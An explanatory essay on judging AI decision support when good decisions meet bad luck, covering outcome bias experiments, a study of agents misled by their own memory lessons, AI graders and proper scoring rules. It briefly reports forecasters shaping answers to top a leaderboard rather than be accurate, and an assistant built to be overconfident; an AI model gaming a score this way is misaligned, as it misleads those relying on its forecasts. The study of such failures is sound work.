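# Evaluating AI decision support when good outcomes and good decisions come apart

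## How a good decision can end badly

AI decision support is software that gives a person a forecast, recommendation or other analysis before they make a decision. Its users might include a flood warning officer, a doctor ordering tests or a judge deciding whether to release a defendant. To find out whether such a tool helps, evaluators have to judge the decisions people make with it. The two easiest measures are the results of those decisions and how often people follow the tool's advice. Both are poor measures, because results depend partly on chance and the advice may be bad.

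Decision analysts, who study how to choose well under uncertainty, separate a decision from its outcome. They define decision quality as how good a choice was given the options, information and aims at the time it was made, regardless of what happened next. Most people accept this distinction when they hear it but find it harder to apply. An example with round numbers helps.

### A town, a river and a one-in-ten chance

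An official must decide tonight whether to evacuate a town. Evacuating means a loss of 20, in a unit the official uses to combine money, disruption and danger. If people stay, the loss is 100 if the river floods and zero if it doesn't. According to the best available forecast, the chance of a flood is 10%.

A payoff is a number for how good or bad a result is for the decision-maker, and a loss is just a negative payoff. The expected payoff of a choice is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. For staying, that is

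0.10 × (−100) + 0.90 × 0 = −10

and for evacuating it is −20, flood or no flood. Staying has half the expected loss, so staying is the better decision. One time in ten it ends with the town under water and everyone still in it.

The official should evacuate whenever the chance of a flood is above 20%. If that chance is *p*, staying has an expected loss of 100*p* and evacuating has a certain loss of 20, so the two are equal when *p* = 20/100. Comparing the two possible mistakes gives the same threshold. A needless evacuation wastes 20, while a flood that catches people at home causes a loss 80 greater than evacuating would have. The second mistake is four times as bad, so it is worth risking up to four needless evacuations to avoid one disaster, which means evacuating even if a flood comes only one time in five, or 20% of the time.

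Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to work by Ångström in 1922. The rule is to act when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, uses this rule to estimate the value of the model's forecasts to users who should act at different levels of risk. If a second town had a big hospital to empty and evacuation cost 40, its threshold would be 40%. If both towns faced a 30% risk, the first should evacuate and the second should stay. A tool that gave both towns the same advice would be wrong for one of them, even if its forecast were good.

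The model is crude. For example, it assumes that evacuation prevents the whole loss. If evacuation saved the people but not the houses, preventing only 80 of the 100, the threshold would rise to 25%. The important thing for judging the official is that somebody has written the numbers down. Taggart and Wilke (2025) make this point about real warning services in *Warnings based on risk matrices*. When the criteria are vague, two forecasters with identical probabilities can issue different warnings, and there is less scope to check their performance afterwards.

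### Four combinations, and what counts as luck

With two choices and two things the river can do, there are four cases. A "good outcome" here means that the choice cost less than the alternative would have.

| Choice at a 10% flood risk | No flood (nine times in ten) | Flood (one time in ten) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay: good decision | Good outcome, loss of 0 | Bad outcome, loss of 100 |
| Evacuate: poor decision | Bad outcome, 20 spent for nothing | Good outcome, 20 spent and 100 avoided |

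Luck is the part of a result that comes from chance rather than from the choice. In this example, it equals the actual payoff minus the expected payoff. For an official who stays, the expected payoff is −10. If the town floods, the payoff is −100, so luck accounts for −90. If the town stays dry, the payoff is 0, so luck accounts for +10. Weighted by their probabilities, these amounts cancel (0.1 × −90 + 0.9 × 10 = 0), so luck should average out over enough decisions, though that may be more decisions than anyone can make.

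A poor decision can even end well most of the time. Suppose the forecast had been 40%. Staying would then be a bad mistake, with an expected loss of 40 against 20 for leaving, but six times in ten the town would stay dry and the official who stayed would avoid the loss of 20 from leaving. An evaluator who counted how often each choice turned out right would prefer staying. *Closing the Decision Quality Gap* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2024) gives the example of someone who drives home after too many drinks and arrives safely. Driving was still a bad decision, even though most such drives presumably end without a crash.

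### What the official knew

A week after the flood, an inspector finds an old crack in the levee. Whether this makes staying a poor decision depends on who knew about the crack and when. If nobody could have known, the crack has no bearing on the choice. If the official already had a report on it, 10% was the wrong figure to use and the decision should be re-evaluated. If the official could have sent someone to inspect the levee but didn't, there is a second decision to evaluate, because whether to inspect is itself a decision. Its merit depends on the value of information, which is how much the expected payoff rises when the decision-maker can use a piece of information before choosing.

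The psychologists Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, distinguish information that only the decision-maker had, information that only the later judge has, and information they share. Only the judge knows the outcome. If the judge already has all the relevant information the decision-maker had, learning the outcome should not change the judge's verdict on the decision. Psychologists call such a change outcome bias.

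Baron and Hershey don't conclude that results are worthless as evidence. A judge who doesn't know what the official knew can reasonably treat a flood as a hint that there were warning signs. Results can also correct the probabilities used in later, similar decisions. Someone who draws cards from a deck of unknown make-up learns about the deck from each draw, while someone who knows the deck is ordinary, and puts each card back, learns nothing. Similarly, if towns with a "10%" forecast keep flooding three times in ten, the forecasts need fixing. This is a good reason to keep records of outcomes, but not to blame an official who had only the 10% forecast.

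In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) ask researchers designing experiments to specify the possible states of the world, the information shown to the participant and how it relates to those states, the available actions, and a rule that scores each action in each state. The best decision is the action with the highest expected score, given what a perfectly rational person could have worked out from that information. So a participant who sees a weather forecast and takes an umbrella has not decided wrongly just because the simulated day turned out dry.

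Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's choices, but only 10 of the 39 had given participants enough information to identify the best choice in at least one version of the task. In the other 29, it is hard to tell whether people decided badly or were solving a different problem from the one the researchers had in mind.

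### Why counting results helps only slowly

One flood proves little about which policy is better, but collecting results from many towns will eventually show it.

Ten towns each have an independent 10% chance of flooding. Evacuating all ten costs 200, and staying in all ten costs 100 for each town that floods, so always evacuating wins only if three or more flood. If two flood, the policies tie. The chances of no flood, one flood and two floods are about 34.9%, 38.7% and 19.4%, which leaves 7.0% for three or more. With a single town, always evacuating, the worse policy, came out ahead 10% of the time. Ten times as much evidence lowers that only to 7%, and it takes 50 towns to bring it just under 1%.

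This is also an easy comparison, because one policy has twice the expected loss of the other. If the chance of a flood rises to 15%, staying has an expected loss of 15 against 20, and the worse policy has the lower total loss over ten towns about 18% of the time. Two AI tools that both give fairly sensible advice may well have expected losses even closer than these.

Now suppose all ten towns are on the same river, so that they flood together or not at all. In nine years out of ten there is no flood, and staying costs nothing and does better. In one year out of ten every town floods, and staying costs 1,000 against 200 for evacuating, so always evacuating does better. Always evacuating, the worse policy, therefore wins 10% of the time, whether there are one, ten or a thousand towns. When towns share their luck like this, adding more makes the result look more solid but no more informative,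 because together they provide only one independent observation. In a flood year, an analyst who treated a thousand such towns as independent would report near-certainty in favour of the wrong policy.

Real cases usually lie between these extremes, but even a little shared luck limits how much averaging over more towns can reduce the spread. In one town, the loss from staying has a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread around the average) of 30. If the towns are independent, the standard deviation of their average loss shrinks towards zero as more are included. With a correlation of just 0.1 between any two towns, it never falls below about 9.5, however many there are, which is nearly as large as the gap of 10 between the two policies.

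*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a forecasting system that, in September 2024, has to predict political and economic events of 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the US presidential election. An honest forecaster works out each probability under both possible winners and averages them. A forecaster that assumes one winner will do very well if the guess is right and badly if it is wrong. With enough systems on the leaderboard, some will have guessed correctly, and the one at the top may owe its place to overconfidence. It is unclear whether current language models behave like this, but human contestants do. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to shaping his answers to maximise his chance of winning, even though this made them less accurate. The paper recommends testing forecasters over several separate periods with different start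 dates, so that a single election doesn't affect all the results.

The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* tells students that "on average, consistently better decisions lead to consistently better outcomes". That is true over a long enough run of reasonably independent gambles, which a company doesn't get from trying an AI tool for one year in one market.

Shared luck also complicates the claim that staying was right. A governor responsible for all ten towns might accept a certain cost of 200 to rule out any chance of losing 1,000. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) studies this kind of preference. In its example, a hazard strikes on one day in thirty on average, and protection costs a tenth of the loss. The warning system with the lowest expected loss raises false alarms on 8% of the safe days. The system that minimises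 the risk of a very large total loss over the month raises them on 23%. The two settings serve different aims, so an evaluator who doesn't know the aim can't say which is better. The flood example avoids the problem by assuming that the figures of 20 and 100 already include how much the official dreads a disaster.

### The six elements, and a checklist anyone can pass

The official can use expected payoff to choose the better of two options, but not to check whether those were the right two to consider. The people who made decision analysis a profession cared a good deal about that gap. According to OR/MS Today's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard coined the field's name after a participant in a General Electric seminar asked whether his methods could help with a decision about nuclear waste. In 1981 he founded a consulting firm with Carl Spetzler and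 Jim Matheson, who had headed a decision analysis group at the Stanford Research Institute. One of their clients, Myron Tribus, a convert to the "total quality" movement in manufacturing, helped turn their methods into a standard they called decision quality.

*The Requirements for Decision Quality*, a chapter of Spetzler's 2016 book, explains the standard's six elements. The frame settles what the decision is about. Alternatives are what the decision-maker can do, information is what they know and believe, and values are what they want. Reasoning combines these into a choice. Commitment to action comes last, because an intention that nobody carries out has little practical value. OR/MS Today connects this element with experience in large organisations, where a clear answer often led to no action. Spetzler and colleagues compare the six elements to links in a chain, because a decision is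 no better than its weakest element.

In the flood example, the main weakness seems to be the set of alternatives considered. Suppose the official could move only the people in the lowest streets, at a cost of 4, and that this would prevent 80 of the 100 in losses. The expected loss would be 4 plus a tenth of the remaining 20, or 6, which is lower than for either staying or leaving. An official who never thought of this option would miss the best choice even if the arithmetic was correct.

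Spetzler and colleagues hold that a decision-maker has reached 100% on an element of the list once satisfied that further effort isn't worth the time or expense. This is a sensible rule for when to stop thinking, but it makes the list a flawed test of quality because the person being assessed is also the assessor. The Decision Education Foundation's version has people check that they have "fully satisfied" themselves on each of the six elements. An overconfident official who has misread the river gauge and thinks the chance of a flood is 2% will be satisfied on all six sooner than a careful one.

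In *Quality of Decision-Making Processes in Teams*, Schirmer, Fußwinkel and colleagues (2026) asked 461 employees in Germany to recall a team decision and rate it on the six elements. The ratings explained about 57% of the variation in how successful people thought the decision had been. Good process may lead to success, but people who liked the result may also have remembered the process more favorably. Schirmer and colleagues warn that people struggle to judge the two separately.

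Their figures on AI are even more problematic. Among 40 employees who had used AI in their decision, trust in the AI explained 44% of the variation in how they rated its effect on the process. In a comparison group of 40 who had used no AI and only imagined having it, trust explained 49%. Since trust predicted the ratings about equally well whether the AI was real or imagined, the ratings probably reflect people's attitude to AI at least as much as anything the AI did.

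The six elements are still a good guide to where a decision might have gone wrong. An outsider can check some of them, such as whether the reasoning fits the stated numbers or whether the official ignored an available report. Values are harder to check. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide with its own shorter list, also requires a good decision to fit the values of the person or organisation it serves. An evaluator therefore has to find out what those values are before scoring the decision.

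### Two ways to mark an AI tool wrongly

An evaluation of AI decision support can wrongly reward lucky results. For example, a tool that recommends evacuation at every 10% risk of flooding will score very well in a year when the river floods. Testing the tool on past cases with "correct" answers does not always prevent this, because those answers may themselves be based on how each case turned out, as Helzner (2026) points out in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

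An evaluation can also go wrong by rewarding agreement with the AI. An official who evacuates a town at a 10% risk because the tool recommended it would get full marks, even though evacuating doubles the town's expected loss from 10 to 20.

A common fix for the agreement problem is to give credit only for agreeing with the AI when it is correct and disagreeing when it is not. Hullman and colleagues list this among several competing definitions of "appropriate reliance". But if "correct" means that the prediction matched what happened, the score again depends on luck. Suppose the AI predicts no flood, the official agrees that the risk is 10% and stays, and the river rises anyway. The official made the better choice given the information available, but the evaluation records it as trusting the AI too much.

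## The surgeon experiments, and AI agents that learn from chance

Luck in a score would do less harm if reviewers could ignore the outcome when they judge a decision. Baron and Hershey ran five experiments, mostly with students, to test whether people can do this. Participants read about a decision, learned its outcome, and then judged the decision or the person who made it.

### A heart operation, a roulette wheel and two decks of cards

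In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical cases. One was about a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died.

Operating was the better choice if only years of life count. It offered a 92% chance of 15 more years, an average of 13.8, compared with 10 years without surgery. Baron and Hershey chose the 8% risk of death after a pilot study, to make the choice look difficult. They asked students to rate the decision itself, from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) through 0 (both choices equally good) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The physician's decision averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05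 when he died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70 points.

That is probably an underestimate, because each student rated both versions of a case, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Students gave both versions the same rating in 46% of the pairs. In the rest, they rated the successful version higher almost five times as often as the unsuccessful one.

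A real physician may know more than a short description tells the rater, so the third experiment used money instead. The instructions said that a fair roulette wheel settled every gamble and that the person choosing knew nothing more than the rater did. A man could have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a new scale from −30 to 30, raters gave his decision to gamble an average of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected ratings even when he turned it down, as his decision to take the $200 averaged 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

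In the last experiment, each of 111 students saw only one result, so nobody could compare versions. They imagined another student drawing cards for both of them, with each red card winning them $20 apiece. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery" deck of unknown make-up. In one version, the other student drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck is short of reds, but makes little sense after a red one. So a student who lost twice had decided better than one who won twice. Of the 29 who read about two wins, 13 became more willing to let this person choose for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about two losses, three became more willing and 12 less.

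### Do people think results should count?

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in the first experiment whether results should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had still rated successes higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, and all four had also rated successes higher. In the fourth experiment, the researchers told raters that the physician had no further information and no say in who operated, and they discarded ratings from anyone who thought results should count. The bias was smaller but remained, at 2.9 points on the 60-point scale.

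*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case online with 692 people, who each read one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient made the choice himself, the average ratings were 1.76 and 0.90. These gaps are 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations, large for a psychology experiment.

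In the replication, unlike the original, most participants thought that results should count. The average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes", and only 44 people said no. Those 44 still rated successes higher than failures, 1.71 against 0.96. The idea that people know results are irrelevant but are swayed by them anyway therefore fits a few Pennsylvania students better than it fits the wider public. Some participants may have been defending the rating they had just given, and some might have answered differently if the question had explained the difference between a decision and its result. Still, an evaluator who tells graders to "judge the decision" shouldn't assume that they will take this to mean ignoring the result.

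As Aiyer and colleagues point out, neither study included raters who never learned the result. The experiments therefore can't separate undeserved blame for bad luck from undeserved credit for good luck.

### Hindsight bias is a different mistake

Hindsight bias makes a past event seem more predictable than it was. The psychologist Fischhoff reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975) that people who were told how an event had turned out judged that outcome more likely, whether or not what they were told was true. They were mostly unaware of the effect. They also overestimated what they would have known without being told, and what other people who weren't told had known.

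Suppose an inspector reviews the official who kept people at home when the flood risk was 10%. With hindsight bias, the inspector concludes after the flood that anyone could have seen the risk was more like 40%. With outcome bias, the inspector accepts the 10% figure but still marks the official down because the streets flooded. Both biases can occur at once, but they need different remedies. A dated forecast protects against hindsight bias because it records what the probability was. It does much less to prevent outcome bias, since Baron and Hershey's raters showed that bias even though they were given the probabilities.

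Baron and Hershey suspected that a bad result biases people's judgment of a decision partly by drawing attention to the arguments against it, such as the 8% risk of death from surgery. They found signs of this when a physician had chosen surgery, but not when the patient had, and concluded that it could explain only part of the bias.

### An agent's notes to itself

AI agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Increasingly, they write "lessons" after a run and read them before later runs. If a sound choice fails by chance, the lesson may advise later runs against it. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, measured how often this happens.

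The study used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices. Each task had two interchangeable tools that cost the same. A log gave their results over the last 180 to 365 runs, in which the better tool succeeded 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%. In one sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, so it would not justify switching tools.

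For each task, Nakayashiki scripted four versions of a previous run, in which an agent called either the better or the worse tool and the call either succeeded or failed. The failures were temporary errors, such as a server being briefly unavailable. A model then wrote a lesson from the run using the released instructions of ReasoningBank, a memory system for agents that has one instruction for successful runs and another for failed ones. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and had to name the tool it would call first next time.

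Only that memory item varied, so any difference in choices must come from it. It could be the lesson from the run just reported, the lesson from the version with the opposite result, an irrelevant fact about the task, or a bare order to use the worse tool. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers, and Nakayashiki had registered the analysis in advance.

After a chance failure of the better tool, models that read the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs. With the irrelevant fact the figure was 0.4%, and with the lesson from a success it was also 0.4%. The main estimate subtracts the same comparison after a success, when the rate was 0.1% with either item:

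(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

The study reports this as +0.112, with a 95% interval from 0.097 to 0.126.

A lesson written by Qwen 3.8 Max shows how the mistake can happen. After a backup tool failed, the model advised trying the other tool immediately, in the same run, which is sensible. In the next session, the model treated this as advice about which tool to *start* with, and picked one with 196 successes in 365 over one with 309. After a similar failure in a shipping task, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that one failure was normal variation and that the choice had been sound. Failure lessons also seem to need a recent failure to have this effect. When the previous run had succeeded, the same lessons led to the worse tool only 0.2% of the time.

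Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool happened to succeed, models chose it again in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact. The estimated effect was +0.002, with an interval that included zero. This may be because the evidence in the log clearly favoured the other tool. ReasoningBank's instructions may also matter, because after a failure the model has to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, as if something needed fixing.

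### Different models and different instructions

Nakayashiki tried two changes to the writing instructions. The first added a three-sentence note instructing the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, and to recommend something else only if it wasn't. The second replaced the separate instructions for successes and failures with a single instruction for both, which invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change. The table shows how often models chose the worse tool after a chance failure, for the six models with a clear effect and for all eleven together.

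| Model | Lesson, original instructions | Lesson, with added note | Lesson, single instruction | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
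| All 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

With their lesson in memory, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a chance failure. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so about 5% of the time and GPT-6 Luna about 3%. Since each model read only its own lessons, the study can't show whether the weaker performers wrote worse lessons or read them less carefully.

The added note is close to what Baron and Hershey told their raters, and it too had a limited effect. It clearly helped three of the six models. The single instruction clearly helped five, but it changed two things at once, so it's hard to know which mattered. Mistral Large 4 barely responded to either. Oddly, Kimi K3 always ignored the bare order to use the worse tool, yet its own lessons misled it in one run out of eight, a problem that a developer would have missed by testing only with planted instructions.

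### When a bad result is real evidence

The main objection to this is that results can be informative. A surgeon whose patients keep dying may be a bad surgeon, and a tool that has just failed may be broken.

The objection is strong for human decision-makers when the evaluator doesn't know what they knew. Suppose half of all officials are careful and keep people at home only when the flood risk is 10%, while the other half are careless and do so at 40%. If an inspector with no record of the forecast sees that a town flooded after its official kept people at home, the chance that the official was careless rises from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. But if the 10% forecast is on file, the inspector already knows the decision was careful, and the flood provides no further evidence about it. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the roulette experiment, where the raters knew everything relevant.

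*Lessons from Luck* allows a more direct test. In half of the tasks, the log included a statement that there had been no outages and that failures were independent one-off events. In the other half, it contained only the counts. The effect was +0.042 in tasks with the statement and +0.181 in tasks without it. The two halves contribute equally to the average, so only about a fifth of the overall effect comes from tasks in which switching was a clear mistake. This gives the objection considerable support, and the 11.6% figure shouldn't be read as a rate of clear errors.

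Switching still looks hard to justify in many of the other tasks. In the sample task above, it would make sense only if the better tool's chance of success had fallen below the worse one's 60%. If a failure sometimes meant that the tool was still broken and sure to fail again, there would have to be at least a 28% chance that it was broken now. The models had been told that the log had been stable for months and that both tools were working that day. More importantly, the models given the irrelevant fact were shown the same failure and almost never switched. The lesson only interpreted that failure and added no new observation about the tools. Nakayashiki notes in the models' defense that nobody told them the lesson came from that single run, so they could have thought it reflected wider experience.

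### AI graders, and results that leak

Evaluators increasingly use language models to grade other models' work, but there are reasons to doubt that these graders can judge a decision separately from its result. Nakayashiki cites a replication of an experiment on hindsight and legal responsibility in which language models showed much larger effects than people did. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), a study of AI judges, lists "fallacy oversight" among their known biases, meaning that a judge overlooks errors of reasoning and considers only whether the final result is correct.

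Deleting the result from the file may not be enough to hide it from graders. A model may remember it from training. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a model that was asked, without any documents, which way Amazon's capital spending went in the third quarter of 2020. The model gave "up" a 97% probability, and this was correct. A grader with web access can also come across the answer. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system, estimates that 1.65% of the system's search results contained later knowledge, and concludes that this didn't materially affect its performance. At that rate, if leaks were independent, a grader who reads 20 results per case would see at least one leak in about 28% of cases. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower the figure.

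A case description can leak the answer without stating it. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) gave four language models different descriptions of the same emergency patients. The models named the right diagnosis 25.4% of the time from information available on arrival, and 39.7% of the time from summaries of the kind that benchmarks use, written once the diagnosis was known. Deleting the names of diagnoses from every version left the gap about the same. A writer who knows the diagnosis may choose which symptoms to mention in a way that gives it away. Some of the gap may have a different cause, because the arrival records lacked the doctor's own notes on the patient's story, so Zhu and colleagues treat it as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. The safest material for a grader is a record written before the result existed.

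Evaluators can also check their graders with a test like Baron and Hershey's, showing separate graders the same decision with opposite results and comparing the scores. With AI graders, this is practical to do routinely.

### Holding people to account for process

Employers and courts face the same choice. They can reward or punish people for their results, which is called outcome accountability, or for how they decided, which is called process accountability. Baron and Hershey partly defend punishing by results. It is usually hard to find out what somebody knew, so the severity of the harm can be a clue to negligence. Punishing by results may also set clearer precedents, and results are harder to fake than reasons when people have a motive to mislead their evaluators.

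Outcome accountability can encourage officials to evacuate too often. If an official loses their job whenever a flood catches people at home, and nobody counts needless evacuations, the official's safest policy is to evacuate at any risk of flooding. At a 1% risk, that costs the town 20 to avoid an expected loss of 1. Process accountability removes this incentive but creates an incentive to produce good paperwork. An official who decided on a hunch can write a careful memo the next morning, so officials need to record their reasons before the river rises.

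This evidence is mostly about evaluators. Aiyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which people showed less outcome bias after their attention was drawn to the decision-maker's intentions. Neither their experiment nor Baron and Hershey's varied how decision-makers would be held accountable, so neither shows whether people choose better when someone judges how they decide.

### What hiding the result costs

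Graders should not see a decision's results, at least until they have committed to a score. Without the results, however, they lose a clue to anything the decision-maker knew but did not record. An organisation that ignored results altogether would also be slow to notice a broken tool. Nakayashiki's two changed instructions carry the same risk, because the study never included a failure that signalled a real change, so nobody knows whether the models would still have learned from one. Reviewing the results separately, after the scores are final, avoids most of the loss from hiding them.

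A grader that can't see results may also reward bad advice because it sounds good. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) compared systems that recommend a series of interventions. An AI judge ranked the system with the worst outcome score highest, apparently because that system recommended too much and did so fluently. The study tested only one family of AI judges on one task, and its outcome scores came from the researchers' own model of good decisions, but hiding results still removes one way to catch bad advice that is persuasive.

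Some graders are wrong about what makes a decision good. In Baron and Hershey's second experiment, a woman had a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician had agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance reached 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. Even a positive result would raise her chance of cancer only to about 17%, so the X-ray could not justify treatment and would waste money and carry some danger. Averaged over good and bad results, raters gave the physician who ordered it 14 points and the one who skipped it −5. This 19-point gap was more than twice the largest effect of outcomes in the experiment, and hiding the outcomes would not have removed it. Besides having outcomes hidden, graders need the probabilities and payoffs worked out beforehand.

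## Scoring forecasts: an experiment with AI assistants

Outside invented tasks, graders can rarely work out in advance the true probability of an event such as a flood or a fall in a currency. But forecasters can write down their probabilities before each event, and over many events graders can use a suitable score to tell whose probabilities were closer to the truth. They usually use a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected score when they state what they really believe.

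### Two assistants, one of them made to be bad

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on whether AI assistants make people better forecasters. In November 2023 they asked 991 paid online participants to forecast six quantities for the end of December, such as the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea that month. Each participant had a chat assistant and had to send it at least one message.

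One group used GPT-4 Turbo, then a new model, with instructions based on the habits of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The model had to start from how often similar things had happened (the base rate) and then adjust for the case at hand. A second group used the same model with instructions to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The control group used an older, weaker model with instructions not to forecast.

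The researchers measured error as the absolute difference between the forecast and the true value, limited the influence of extreme answers and put all six questions on a common scale. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the flawed one (28% lower). The difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance.

The table shows the average error on each question. The last two columns show each assistant's error when the researchers asked it directly for a forecast.

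| Question | Control group | Users of good assistant | Users of flawed assistant | Good assistant alone | Flawed assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 | −6% | +13% |
| Migrants arriving by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 | +20% | +471% |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 | −49% | +57% |
| Commercial flights | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −4% | +46% |
| New AI papers | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 | −55% | +322% |
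| Dollar–rouble rate | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | −15% | +70% |

The third question asked for Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power that runs to hundreds of millions in the units used. Many people seem to have given something like the dollar price of a bitcoin instead. The median answer among users of the flawed assistant was five orders of magnitude higher than in the other groups, and therefore closer to the correct value. Without this question, the good assistant cut errors by 41% and the flawed one by 29%, a statistically significant difference.

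That ordering is more plausible, but the researchers chose to drop the question after seeing the data. Users of the flawed assistant also did better on the share index and the number of flights, even though their assistant's forecasts of both were much less accurate.

### Why did the flawed assistant help?

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model may have made people think harder, even when the model's advice was poor. A simpler possibility is that any assistant can prevent wild guesses by giving a figure of roughly the right size.

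Their medians fit the simpler explanation, because a few wild guesses hardly affect a median. Without the Bitcoin question, the median-based error was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the flawed one. So the flawed assistant reduced the average error but nearly doubled the median-based error. It probably kept some people from making enormous mistakes but led many others away from reasonable forecasts.

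The experiment can't show what caused the 24% gain, because the control assistant was both weaker and forbidden to forecast. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether people would have done better on their own. Still, without the flawed assistant as a comparison, the gain would have looked like evidence that good forecasting advice worked.

### Making honesty the best policy

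The researchers also asked three yes-or-no questions to gauge people's skill, and graded the forecasts with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. One question was whether Mike Johnson would cease to be Speaker of the US House of Representatives by the end of 2023. He stayed, so a forecast of 10% scored 0.01 and a forecast of 60% scored 0.36.

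The proof that this score is proper takes only a few lines. Let *p* be the true probability and *q* the forecast. The event happens with probability *p*, giving a score of (1 − *q*)², and otherwise the score is *q*². The expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *q*² − 2*pq* + *p* = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The forecaster has no control over *p*(1 − *p*). The other term is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the best forecast is *p*. Forecasters don't know the true probability, but the same algebra works if they substitute their own belief. Someone who believes the probability is 10% expects a worse score from any other forecast.

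The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so scores closer to zero are better. Its expected value is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* = *p*. It differs from the Brier score mainly in that it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If an event happens after one forecaster said 1% and another said 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and a forecast of zero would have scored minus infinity.

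Absolute error worked well enough for the six quantities, but it is improper for probabilities because forecasters can lower their expected error by misreporting their beliefs. If an event has probability *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected error is *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*. When the true chance is 10%, an honest forecast of 10% has an expected error of 0.18, while a forecast of zero has an expected error of 0.10. Forecasters therefore minimize their expected error by rounding every belief below 50% down to zero and every belief above 50% up to one.

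*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that simple accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, doesn't encourage honesty either. This measure gives a forecast of 51% the same credit as one of 99%.

Even with a proper score, a prize for finishing first can reward gambling, as in the 2022 forecasting contest. Schoenegger and colleagues tried to limit this by drawing three prizewinners at random from the best performers.

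### How many questions it takes

A proper score makes honesty best on average, but on any single question luck can still favour the worse forecast. Take the town with a true flood risk of 10%, and suppose one forecaster says 10% and another says 30%. If the town floods, they score 0.81 and 0.49, so the worse forecast wins by 0.32. If it stays dry, they score 0.01 and 0.09, and the better forecast wins by 0.08. The better forecaster's average advantage is

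0.9 × 0.08 − 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.04

which matches the (*q* − *p*)² of the proof. On one question, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.12. Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.12/√*n*. For an advantage of 0.04 to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, √*n* must be 6, so it takes 36 questions.

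Even with 36 questions, about half of all studies would fall short of the threshold, because the observed difference will vary around 0.04. A study would need a little over 70 questions to have a four-in-five chance of passing it.

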